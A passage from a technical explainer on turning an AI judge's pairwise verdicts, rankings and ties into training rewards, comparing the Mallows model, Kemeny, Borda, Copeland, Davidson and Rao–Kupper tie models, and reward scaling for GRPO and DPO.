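The best-fitting value of $\varphi$ is the one that makes the model's average distance equal to the observed average. In the example, the nine rankings differ from A, B, C, D on 10 pairs in total, or 1.11 per ranking, which gives a $\varphi$ of about 0.34. The corresponding $p$ is 0.75, so under the model the judge puts two neighbors in the right order three times out of four.

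This estimate depends heavily on D, an obviously bad response. Removing D leaves the same 10 errors but halves the number of pairs, so $\varphi$ rises from 0.34 to 0.65. If every order was equally likely beforehand, the order A, B, C, D has a probability of 85% at $\varphi = 0.34$, while the order A, B, C has a probability of only 49% at $\varphi = 0.65$. Including D therefore greatly increases the probability the model assigns to ranking A, B and C in that order, even though the judge's rankings of those three conflict.

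The cause is the assumption that all swaps of neighbors are equally likely. In the Mallows model, exchanging two adjacent responses in the true order multiplies the probability by $\varphi$, whether the two are almost equal or far apart in quality. The fitted model therefore predicts that C stands above D in 75% of rankings, the same rate as for A above B. The judge put C above D all nine times, which would happen only 7% of the time under the model. The model also predicts that A stands above C in 86% of rankings, but the judge put A above C in only 44%. In a score model, the chance of an error depends on the gap between two scores, so the judge can be reliable about D and unreliable about the rest. This is usually more realistic, because judges err most on close pairs. Conitzer and Sandholm mention an extension of the Mallows model in which $p$ rises with the distance between two responses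 in the true order, but that distance is still measured in places, not quality.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large group. This matters little for typical response groups. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and a program can try them all. Sixteen have about 21 trillion, but a program can instead find the best order for each of the 65,536 subsets, starting with single responses and adding one at a time. With 64 responses, a developer may need an approximation.

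### Which rules are maximum likelihood estimates

A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking, as Borda does. Plurality gives one point for first place only, and veto gives one point for every place except last. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that every positional scoring rule gives the best estimate under some noise model with independent votes.

The proof constructs a noise model from the points. It assumes that when response $w$ is the best, the probability of a ranking is proportional to $2^{s}$, where $s$ is the number of points $w$ earns in that ranking. Multiplying over all rankings gives 2 to the power of $w$'s total score, so the response with the highest total is the most probable best response. With Borda points, the example gives $2^{19}$ for A and for B and $2^{16}$ for C, so A and B are equally likely to be the best and C is one eighth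 as likely.

For a whole order of $m$ responses, the construction uses a different base for each place. If $c_i$ is the response in place $i$ of the true order and $s(c_i)$ the points it earns in one ranking, then

$$P(\text{ranking}) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{m} (m+1-i)^{s(c_i)}$$

The true best response gets the base $m$, the next gets $m-1$, and so on down to 1 for the worst. Multiplying over all rankings again adds up each response's points. The product is largest when the bases are in the same order as the totals, which means sorting the responses by total score.

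To show that other rules have no such model, Conitzer and Sandholm merge two sets of votes for which a rule returns the same outcome. If the rule is a maximum likelihood estimate, that outcome maximizes the probability of each set. Since the votes are independent, the probability of the merged set is the product of the two sets' probabilities, so the same outcome also maximizes it. A rule that returns a different outcome for the merged set therefore can't be a maximum likelihood estimate.

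The Bucklin rule changes its answer. It looks for a response that more than half of the rankings put first. If there is none, it looks for responses that more than half put in the top two, then in the top three, and so on. When several pass at the same step, the one with the most votes wins. Take five responses, V to Z:

| Set | Rankings | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × V, W, X, Y, Z; 1 × W, V, X, Y, Z | V, first in 2 of 3 |
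| 2 | 2 × W, Y, V, X, Z; 1 × X, Z, V, W, Y; 1 × X, V, W, Y, Z | V, in the top three of all 4 |
| Merged | All 7 | W, in the top two of 5, against 4 for V |

Copeland fails the same test, as does ranked pairs, which accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Copeland fails because it ignores margins. When two sets are merged, a large majority in one can outweigh a narrow opposite majority in the other, which changes the Copeland scores. Borda totals and Kemeny's counts of agreeing votes add up across sets, so an outcome that is best in both sets is also best in the merged set.

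A rule can also pass the test for whole orders but fail it for winners. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the next response in each ranking. Suppose three rankings are Z, X, Y, four are X, Y, Z, and six are Y, X, Z. Z is eliminated, and X beats Y 7–6. X also wins in a second set of 13 rankings that is identical except that Y and Z trade places. But when the two sets are merged, X has eight first places and the others have nine each, so X is eliminated first.

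Conitzer and Sandholm consider rules with a noise model more natural when the purpose of voting is to pool information. Knowing the model also lets a developer examine its assumptions. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) notes that if only a contrived noise model justifies a rule, a better model may lead to a better rule. The model for Borda winners is rather contrived because it treats all responses except the best as interchangeable. Under that model, D's nine last places would be a coincidence.

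Having a noise model is therefore a weak reason to choose a rule. Veto has one, yet it ties A, B and C in the example because none of them ever comes last. Lacking one can be a real fault, for instance when a developer collects rankings in batches and finds that two batches favor the same response but the combined rankings favor another. But a rule without a noise model can still recover the true order from about as few rankings as any other.

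### Accuracy across noise models

Copeland is such a rule. Caragiannis and colleagues calculated how many rankings each rule needs to recover the whole true order with a given probability, if the Mallows model holds:

| Rule | How the number of rankings needed grows with the number of responses, $n$ |
|---|---|
| Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs | In proportion to $\log n$, the slowest growth any rule can achieve |
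| Borda | No faster than $n^2 \log n$ |
| Plurality | At least exponentially |

Kemeny, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest rankings. Plurality does badly because it counts only first places. With eight responses and a dispersion of 0.34, the worst response comes first about once in 2,900 rankings, so first-place counts barely separate it from the second worst.

We can infer little about a group of four from these growth rates. If the example's fitted model were correct and the rankings were independent, the majorities from nine rankings would match the true order on every pair at least 83% of the time. When they did, Kemeny and Copeland would both return that order.

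A developer doesn't know whether the Mallows model is correct, so Caragiannis and colleagues also considered a much wider class of models. They assumed only that a ranking is more likely the closer it is to the true order in Kendall tau distance. Given enough independent rankings, two large families of rules find the true order under every such model. These are the rules that follow the majorities whenever the majorities form a consistent order, such as Kemeny and Copeland, and the rules based on positions, such as Borda, plurality and Bucklin. The result also holds for two other common distance measures.

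With few rankings, the families can disagree. Caragiannis and colleagues show this with 11 rankings that happen to be the nine in the example, without D, plus two that read B, A, C. Although the two added rankings put B first, they make A the Condorcet winner, because they also put A above C and so break the cycle. A now beats B 6–5 and C 6–5, and B beats C 9–2. Kemeny and Copeland both return A, B, C. But B has 14 wins to A's 12 and is both first and in the top two more often, so every position-based rule puts B first.

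Both answers are valid, each under its own model. Under the Mallows model, A, B, C is the best estimate, though only by 21 votes to 20. B is the best response under the Bradley–Terry model because its large wins over C count in full. If the families still disagree after many more rankings, the noise probably doesn't have the form that Caragiannis and colleagues assumed. A shared bias or a mixture of standards is more likely to explain the disagreement.

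For separate pairwise comparisons, the guarantee for Rank Centrality assumes the Bradley–Terry model. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) proves that Borda and the Bradley–Terry fit find the best order under a weaker condition called low noise, which requires that any response that beats another more than half the time also has the higher average win rate. The 11 rankings violate this condition because A beats B but has the lower average win rate.

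*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2018) proved that counting wins requires close to the minimum possible number of comparisons, however the win probabilities relate to one another. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) extended this to schedules that choose each comparison based on earlier results. Correctly assuming a Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor.

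These are strong results for Borda, but they define the correct order as the order of average win rates, which is what Borda estimates. They show that Borda estimates this order efficiently, but not that average win rate is the right target. The near-copies of C are a reason to doubt that it is, because adding them changed the averages of A and B without changing either response.

Borda also works when the judge can't rank the whole group at once. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris studied online courses in which each student ranks a few other students' assignments, in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (2014). In simulations where graders varied widely in ability and each ranked eight assignments, Borda put more than 88% of all pairs in the right order. They also proved that, with perfect graders, the share of wrong pairs falls faster with the number of assignments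 each grader ranks if no two assignments appear together in more than one grader's set. A judge could likewise rank overlapping sets of eight from a group of 64 responses, arranged to avoid repeated pairings.

All of this assumes that errors are random, but some rankings may be corrupt, for example because a program mistranslated the shuffled labels. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* points out that maximum likelihood estimates have no guarantee when a fraction of the data is corrupted, unlike estimators designed for such data. In the example, one corrupt ranking is enough to change the result. If one A, B, C, D had come back as B, C, A, D, the Kemeny ranking would have been B, C, A, D, by 17 votes to 15.

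In *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick drop the noise model and plan for the worst case. Suppose the developer assumes only that the nine rankings contain at most 12 errors in total. Two orders could then be the true one: A, B, C, D and B, C, A, D. They differ on two pairs, so choosing either risks getting two pairs wrong. The order B, A, C, D differs from each on only one pair, so it is the safest choice, even though the assumption rules it out as the true order. Procaccia and colleagues report that their approach produced significantly more accurate rankings than the alternatives on real data.

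Correlated calls are harder to guard against. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka identified rules that can cope when voters influence one another in unknown ways. These rules can't remove a bias that every ranking shares.

### Deleting the verdicts that cause cycles

Topological Consensus Rewards, the method that Liu and colleagues built for training, applies a rule of this kind to every response group. It has four steps:

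1. The judge compares every pair, and the program draws an arrow from the winner to the loser. A tie produces no arrow.
2. The program builds an order. It moves any response without losses to the front and any response without wins to the back. If neither exists, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses among those that remain.
3. It deletes every arrow that points backward in this order.
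4. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

If the arrows contain no cycle, the program can always find a response without losses, so no arrow points backward and none disappears. The rewards are then Copeland scores. If there are also no ties, normalizing the rewards within the group makes them identical to normalized win rates. The method therefore matters mainly in groups with cycles, which are uncommon among groups of four.

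The second step approximates the order that requires deleting the fewest arrows. Liu and colleagues use a fast procedure because the exact problem is NP-hard. But for the groups of up to eight that they have in mind, a program could check every order. With one verdict per pair, the exact solution is the Kemeny ranking.

The case for deletion rests on the claim that wrong verdicts lie in more cycles than correct ones. We can check this by counting cycles of three. Assume that every verdict is right with probability $p$, and consider two responses that are $d$ places apart in the true order of $n$ responses. There are $d-1$ responses between them. If the verdict on the two is wrong, each response in between completes a cycle when both of its own verdicts are right, which has probability $p^2$. If the verdict is correct, both of the other verdicts have to be wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^2$.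 A response outside the interval completes a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$ in either case. The expected difference is therefore

$$(d-1)\left[p^2-(1-p)^2\right] = (d-1)(2p-1)$$

For eight responses and verdicts that are right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Places apart in the true order | Expected cycles through a wrong verdict | Expected cycles through a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
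| 2 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 3.84 | 0.24 |

The claim that wrong verdicts lie in more cycles holds for responses that are far apart but not for neighbors. Liu and colleagues state that it holds at any distance $d$, but their formula for the responses in between contains the factor $d-1$, which is zero for neighbors. They do say that their argument is mainly about large errors. However, judges make most of their errors on responses of similar quality, where cycles help least.

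Under this noise model, no other method could order two neighboring responses more accurately. Both have the same chance of beating any third response, so only their direct comparison gives evidence about which is better. In a score model, the better of the two also does slightly better against every other response, and Borda or Bradley–Terry scores can use that difference.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong. The share was 76% with eight responses and 92% with twelve, so it would probably be lower still with four. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the rate at 50% to 70% in practice. These figures cover only deleted verdicts. Liu and colleagues don't report how many wrong verdicts the method left in place in the simulations, and a verdict that reverses two neighbors in the ranking often creates no cycle.

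### A three-way cycle without margins

The example is the hardest case for this method. D goes to the back because it has no wins. Each of the other three has one win and one loss among themselves, so the program has to break a tie:

| Taken first | Order | Deleted majority | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Reward of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | C over A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
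| B | B, C, A, D | A over B | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | C, A, B, D | B over C | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |

Any of the three responses can get the highest reward. If the program takes the first response in its list, the reward depends on the order in which the policy happened to write the responses.

Counting cycles can't settle the tie, because each of the three arrows lies in exactly one cycle. The noise model can't settle it either, because it makes all three verdicts equally likely to be wrong. If the judge is right with probability $p$, a three-way cycle contains exactly one wrong verdict with probability $p$ and exactly two with probability $1-p$. The expected number of wrong verdicts is therefore $2-p$, and each verdict is wrong with probability $(2-p)/3$. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, this probability is 40%, so deleting any one verdict is more likely to remove a correct verdict than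 a wrong one.

Averaging the rewards over the three possible orders gives A, B and C a reward of 1 each, the same as their Copeland scores. This at least avoids an arbitrary winner. A developer who has asked the judge more than once can instead keep the vote margins and delete the weakest majority. In the example, this removes C's 5–4 win over A and produces the Kemeny ranking. A would then receive 2 and C would receive 0, even though the judge put C above A in five of the nine rankings.

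## Handling ties

The nine rankings in the example contain no ties, but judges often produce them, either because the instructions allow "tie" as an answer or because two responses get the same score. A developer has to decide how to count a tie in the win matrix, and the right choice depends on what caused the tie.

### What a tie can mean

A judge may return a tie because the two responses are equally good, because it missed a real difference, or because one response is more accurate and the other clearer. A program can also create ties by running each comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and recording a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree.

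| Cause of the tie | How to recognize it | What it implies for the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Without the tie option, the judge's choices split evenly | Equal rewards |
| A difference too small for the judge to notice reliably | Without the tie option, the choices favor one response | Slightly different rewards |
| Conflicting criteria | Judging one criterion at a time gives opposite winners | Someone has to weigh the criteria |
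| Disagreement between the two orders | The same position wins both times | Correct for position bias first |

A judge's choices can split evenly because the two items are equally good or because the judge knows nothing about the subject. Only outside evidence, such as trusted labels, can distinguish the two cases.

A single instruction can merge several of these causes. In their most cautious prompt, Liu and colleagues told their judge to declare a tie if it could not tell which response was better, if the two focused on different aspects, or if the difference was too small. The win matrix then records all three cases the same way.

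Ties between separately scored responses often hide a usable preference. As described earlier, when GPT-4o's most likely scores tied, the response with the higher average score was still the right one 72% of the time. When Wang and colleagues rounded the average scores to whole numbers, 16% of pairs tied on a nine-point scale, but only 3% tied on a 99-point scale. Among the pairs that tied on the 99-point scale, the response with the higher unrounded average was right just 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The finer scale had therefore removed most of the ties that hid a preference.

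If the favored response in a tie has a 72% chance of being better, counting the tie as a win for that response gives an average squared error of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for half a win each. Recording 0.72 of a win lowers the error to 0.20.

### One set of verdicts, three score gaps

Suppose a judge compares responses X and Y ten times. X wins three comparisons, Y wins one, and six are ties. The estimated score gap depends on how the developer treats the ties:

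| Treatment | Calculation | Score gap | Ties that X would win if the judge had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | $\ln(6/4)$ | 0.41 | 3 of 6 |
| Rao–Kupper model | $\tfrac12\left[\ln(3/7)-\ln(1/9)\right]$ | 0.68 | 3.6 of 6 |
| Davidson model | $\ln(3/1)$ | 1.10 | 4.5 of 6 |
| Dropping the ties | $\ln(3/1)$ | 1.10 | 4.5 of 6 |

The gaps differ almost threefold for the reasons given in the last column. Counting ties as half wins treats them as evidence of equality, so the six ties split evenly. Dropping the ties assumes they would have split three to one, like the decided comparisons. The other two methods extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving ties their own probability.

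Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe the reasoning behind both. Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive small differences. The judge sees the score gap with some random noise and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold $\eta$. With strengths $\theta_i = e^{s_i}$ and $\nu = e^{\eta} \ge 1$, this gives

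$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\nu\theta_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\theta_i\theta_j}{(\theta_i+\nu\theta_j)(\theta_j+\nu\theta_i)}$$

A gap of 0.68 and a threshold of 1.52 reproduce X's observed record against Y of 30% wins, 10% losses and 60% ties. Since X is better, slightly more than half of the perceived gaps below the threshold favor X.

Davidson started in 1970 from Luce's axiom of choice, which requires the odds of a win against a loss to equal $\theta_i/\theta_j$. He added the assumption that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

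$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j+\nu\sqrt{\theta_i\theta_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\theta_i\theta_j}}{\theta_i+\theta_j+\nu\sqrt{\theta_i\theta_j}}$$

Here $\nu$ can be zero or any positive number. X has three wins for each loss, so its strength must be three times Y's, however many ties there are. Sixty more ties would lower the half-win gap from 0.41 to 0.06 and the Rao–Kupper gap from 0.68 to 0.56, but the Davidson gap would stay at 1.10.

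With only one pair, $\nu$ can account for all the ties. If a developer estimates one $\nu$ from many pairs, an unusually high number of ties in one pair is evidence that its two responses are close. For example, if other data show that equally good responses tie half the time, the gap between X and Y is 0.50 under Rao–Kupper and 0.81 under Davidson.

With more than two responses, Davidson's model can rank them differently than dropping the ties does. Suppose X has three wins, one loss and six ties against a third response, Z, while Y has seven wins and three losses against Z. Dropping the ties puts X ahead, with 75% of its decided comparisons to Y's 70%. Counting each tie as half a win puts Y ahead, 70% to 60%. Davidson's model with a shared $\nu$ also puts Y ahead, because its likelihood depends on each response's wins plus half its ties. When the judge has compared every pair equally often,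 Davidson's model always gives the same order as counting ties as half wins.

We cannot tell from ten verdicts which treatment is right. The gap of 1.10 is estimated from four decided comparisons, with a standard error of about 1.15. With 1,000 verdicts in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.12, but the treatments would still differ by 0.69.

When ties come from swapping the order, position bias can settle the question. Suppose each of the ten verdicts combines two calls, and in all six ties the response listed first won both times. X then won nine of ten calls when listed first and three of ten when listed second. If the calls are independent, the Bradley–Terry model with a first-position advantage, described earlier, gives a gap of 0.68. This matches the Rao–Kupper result because the position advantage plays the same role as the threshold. X wins in both orders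 only when its perceived lead exceeds that advantage.

### Forcing the judge to choose

A developer can avoid ties by telling the judge to pick a winner every time. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that this can shrink the estimated gaps. They assumed that the Rao–Kupper model is correct and that people who are forced to choose between tied responses do so at random. If $\Delta$ is the true gap, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data then gives

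$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}$$

The added term always pulls the gap toward zero. For X and Y, it shrinks the Rao–Kupper gap from 0.68 to 0.41. This matches the half-win result because random choices give each response half of the ties on average. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose subtracting this term during training when the data contain no ties. They also report that models trained with ties beat models trained without them, on data in which language models had labeled the ties.

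Their theorem assumes that a judge forced to choose between tied responses picks at random. But in Rao and Kupper's account, the judge still perceives a small difference in a tied pair. If it follows that perception when forced to choose, X wins with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of 0.68, and the estimate is unbiased. The preferences hidden in GPT-4o's tied scores suggest that an AI judge's forced choices would not be entirely random. The judge may also pick whichever response it reads first, which is not random but gives no information about which response is better.

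### Ties in chatbot rankings

The largest test of these models is *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which fitted 30 models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. Chatbot Arena had previously counted a tie as half a win. The standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which use one tie parameter for all pairs, had errors of more than 10% on ties. Letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced these errors by two orders of magnitude.

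The better fit hardly changed the ranking of the top chatbots, which was stable across models of very different complexity, though the lower ranks moved more. Modeling ties therefore matters more for predicted probabilities than for the order of the top chatbots. A single response group has far too few verdicts to estimate separate tie parameters, so a developer would have to estimate them across many prompts, for example with one parameter for each type of task.

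Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether a tie shows that two chatbots are equally good. They replayed three sets of Arena votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates after ties, predictions improved by between 0.5% and 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though they still had to predict ties. For example, the accuracy of Bradley–Terry ratings on votes about search tools rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

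Ties depended more on the question than on the gap between the two chatbots' ratings. They were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on highly objective questions. The rating gap made little difference, except that ties were 4% to 11% rarer among the most unequal pairs.

This is a good reason to ignore ties when rating chatbots, because two models of unequal ability can both answer an easy question perfectly. It doesn't apply to a response group, where the aim is to score the answers to one prompt, so two equally good answers to an easy question should get equal rewards. The votes also came from people, and AI judges may produce ties for other reasons.

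### Rankings in tiers

A judge that ranks a whole group can return tiers instead of a strict order, such as A first, B and C tied, then D. The simplest way to score tiers is to give tied responses the average of the places they share. B and C occupy second and third place, so each gets rank 2.5.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, use an equivalent score to train a model that reasons about images. If $b_i$ is the number of responses in lower tiers, $c_i$ the number of other responses in the same tier and $n$ the size of the group, the tie-aware win rate is

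$$\frac{b_i + \tfrac12 c_i}{n-1}$$

In the example, A gets 3/3 = 1, B and C get 1.5/3 = 0.5 each, and D gets 0. The two responses in each pair receive exactly one point between them, so the group's mean is always 0.5, and the rewards minus the mean are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. If B and C were both given second place, they would receive two points between them for their tie. Each would then get a reward of 0.67, and a response could gain reward merely by tying.

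If the whole group ties, every response gets 0.5 and the ranking gives the policy no learning signal. A program that divides by the standard deviation must add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A near-total tie can exaggerate a small difference. If a judge puts one of eight responses slightly ahead of the other seven, which tie, that response gets 1 and the others get 0.43, however small its lead. Standardization can enlarge the difference further.

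Jia and colleagues make a total tie less harmful by combining the ranking with a check of the final answer. The judge ranks only the responses with correct answers, and each response's centered ranking score is added to a reward of 1 for being correct. A group with some wrong answers therefore still provides a training signal when all its correct responses tie. The trained model's answer was both correct and consistent with its written reasoning 47.4% of the time with the answer check alone, 52.3% when the judge also scored each response separately, and 54.7% with the tiered ranking. These results support ranking the responses together, but they do not isolate the effect of allowing ties.

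One way to handle tiers with Plackett–Luce scores is to treat the order of tied responses as unknown. If B and C tie between A and D, a developer can add the probabilities of the orders A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. When the whole group is just two tied responses, the probabilities of the two orders always sum to 1, so this method is equivalent to dropping the tie.

Alternatively, a tie can be an outcome of its own, as in Davidson's model. The software that Turner and colleagues describe lets the judge choose a tied set at any step, with a weight proportional to the geometric mean of its members' strengths. If ties involve at most two responses, the probability of the tiers in the example is

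$$\frac{\theta_A}{\sum_i\theta_i+\delta\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{\theta_i\theta_j}}\cdot\frac{\delta\sqrt{\theta_B\theta_C}}{\theta_B+\theta_C+\theta_D+\delta\left(\sqrt{\theta_B\theta_C}+\sqrt{\theta_B\theta_D}+\sqrt{\theta_C\theta_D}\right)}$$

The sums in the first fraction cover all four responses, and $\delta$ controls how common ties are. D is the only response left at the last step, so that step has probability 1. For two responses, the formula reduces to Davidson's.

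### Tied pairs in preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without computing a separate reward. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to scores that measure how much more probable each response is under the policy than under a reference model. Training on a pair increases the margin, which is the winner's score minus the loser's. Developers usually discard tied pairs.

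Chen and colleagues tested whether tied pairs could be useful in training. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the policy worse. When they replaced DPO's Bradley–Terry model with Rao–Kupper or Davidson, training pushed the margins of tied pairs toward zero and the loss of quality disappeared. The resulting policies were about as good as those trained on clear pairs alone, but stayed closer to the reference model. A summarization experiment gave similar results.

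The tie models also improved the policy's ability to recognize ties. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, its margins identified 87.1% of new clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied ones. Rao–Kupper training on both kinds raised the share of ties identified to 71.7% but lowered the share of clear pairs to 74.5%. These results all concern ties between responses of nearly equal measured quality. Training toward a margin of zero keeps the two responses' relative probabilities as they were, which is reasonable for equal responses. If the judge could not tell which response was better, the pair gives no reason to hold the margin at zero, and dropping it is safer.

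*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) extends this work to data with unmarked ties. The method compares each pair's margin with the recent average to set three weights, one each for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie. It uses these weights to mix the usual DPO loss, the same loss with the labels swapped, and a loss that shrinks the margin. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with exact ties, the resulting policy won 68.5% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary DPO on the same data. Without the added ties, the figure was 58.3%.

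Allowing for ties helped little on ordinary data. In a test with a small model, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the option to reverse labels lowered it to 51.6%. Wrong labels seem to be a bigger problem than unmarked ties, at least in these data. The method is also poor at identifying ties between real responses. On a separate set of human judgments, the average tie weight was 0.100 for pairs that most people called a tie and 0.081 for pairs on which everyone preferred the same response.

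### Decisive and cautious judge prompts

The judge's instructions also affect how many ties there are to handle. Liu and colleagues trained policies with four different prompts for one judge, Qwen3-32B, and tested them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests:

| Instruction on ties | Accuracy | Groups with a cycle | Arena-Hard, win-rate reward | Arena-Hard, Topological Consensus Rewards |
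|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a winner, with detailed criteria | 85.7% | 6.7% | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| Prefer a winner, in a short prompt | 84.2% | 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| Mixed advice | 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Declare a tie whenever in doubt | 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.6 | 52.4 |

Liu and colleagues see a trade-off in which decisive prompts make the judge more accurate but less stable. Part of this pattern follows from how they count cycles. A tie cannot be part of a cycle, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have a cycle rate of zero. If extra ties fell at random and reduced the share of decided comparisons by 30%, cycles of three would fall by about two thirds, because each needs three decided comparisons and $0.7^3$ is 0.34. That would account for the whole drop from 6.7% to 2.3%.

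The accuracy figures may have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues say in a caption that they exclude ties, but in their written procedure they count a tie as an error. If they excluded ties, accuracy should rise when a judge picks a winner only if it is confident, so the fall to 76.8% suggests that they counted ties as errors. The cautious prompt may therefore have led the judge to declare more ties without making its verdicts worse.

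The cautious prompt did not clearly harm the trained policies. It gave the best result with the win-rate reward and the second-best with Topological Consensus Rewards, but the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also report 51.6 in their main comparison for what appears to be the same setup that scored 50.6 here. A developer choosing between prompts should measure the tie rate and the accuracy on decided pairs separately, because caution can look like error in a single accuracy figure.

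## Converting the aggregate into a policy update

GRPO computes advantages from the sizes of the rewards, so putting the responses in order is not enough. The developer also has to decide how far apart their rewards should be. In the example, this decision can change whether training makes C more or less likely, even if the order stays the same.

Standardizing rewards within a group removes some differences between reward scales. Subtracting the group's mean removes any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant that multiplies them. For example, *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) had a judge compare 24 jokes per prompt, fitted Bradley–Terry scores, converted them to Elo ratings and standardized the ratings within each group. An Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry score multiplied by about 174, plus a constant, so the original scores would have given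 the same advantages.

The multiplier does matter if the program skips the division or adds a second reward. Yang and colleagues rescale tournament points so that the worst response always gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add a reward of 1 for correct formatting. The best response's lead over the worst therefore counts as much as correct formatting, however small that lead was before rescaling.

### Four reward scales

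The relative spacing of the rewards never cancels out. Suppose four responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the judge's verdicts match the model exactly. Four common scales then give these standardized advantages:

| Reward | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted log-score, $s$ | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Win rate | 1.33 | 0.48 | −0.48 | −1.33 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
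| Fitted strength, $e^s$ | 1.65 | −0.05 | −0.68 | −0.91 |

Log-scores, win rates and ranks nearly agree here because the scores are evenly spaced. The strengths are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The second-best response is just below the group's mean of 0.25, so training on strengths would promote only the best response.

When the gaps are uneven, the other three scales also differ from one another. Widening a score gap from 0 to 1 raises the better response's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but widening it from 4 to 5 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The two changes are the same size in log-scores, while the second is tiny in win rates. Ranks don't reflect the size of a gap at all. Log-scores therefore keep the most information if the model is right, but they are the least stable, since a response that never wins has a score of minus infinity.

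Ranks can be spaced unevenly. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) replaces ranks with the matching quantiles of a normal distribution, which puts wider gaps at the top and bottom of the group than in the middle.

Jia and colleagues tested how much the spacing matters by training a policy with four ways of turning a judge's tiers into rewards: tie-aware win rates, evenly spaced tiers, exponentially decaying scores and inverse ranks. Inverse ranks (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4) resemble strengths in that they give the second of four responses an advantage of −0.07, whereas evenly spaced tiers give it +0.45. Yet the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning varied only from 53.2% to 54.7%. They conclude that the exact mapping matters much less than the comparison, though the 1.5-point spread is more than half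 of the 2.4 points by which their best mapping beat separate scoring. All four mappings were added to a reward for correctness and kept the judge's order, so the test doesn't cover aggregation rules that disagree about the order.

### Averaging ballots and rewarding by rank

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, describe a system that uses rank spacing with several judges. It trains a model to control robots and smart toys, with eight responses per prompt. The ranking reward takes four steps:

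1. Each judge sees the whole group and sorts it into tiers. Tied responses share their average place.
2. The program converts each place $r$ into $(n-r)/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the size of the group, and takes a weighted average over the judges. It drops any invalid ballot and rescales the other weights.
3. It ranks the responses again by these averages, keeping ties.
4. A response in final place $\bar r$ receives the reward

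$$0.3 + 0.7\,\frac{n-\bar r}{n-1}$$

In the total reward, the ranking reward has a weight of 0.3, a score for reasoning quality has 0.4, and a score for keeping to the user's current goals has 0.3. If the program can compute all three, a response that moves from last place to first gains 0.21 before any penalties for format and length. If every response in a group fails a hard check, the program skips both the ranking and the update, because the least bad failure would otherwise receive a positive advantage.

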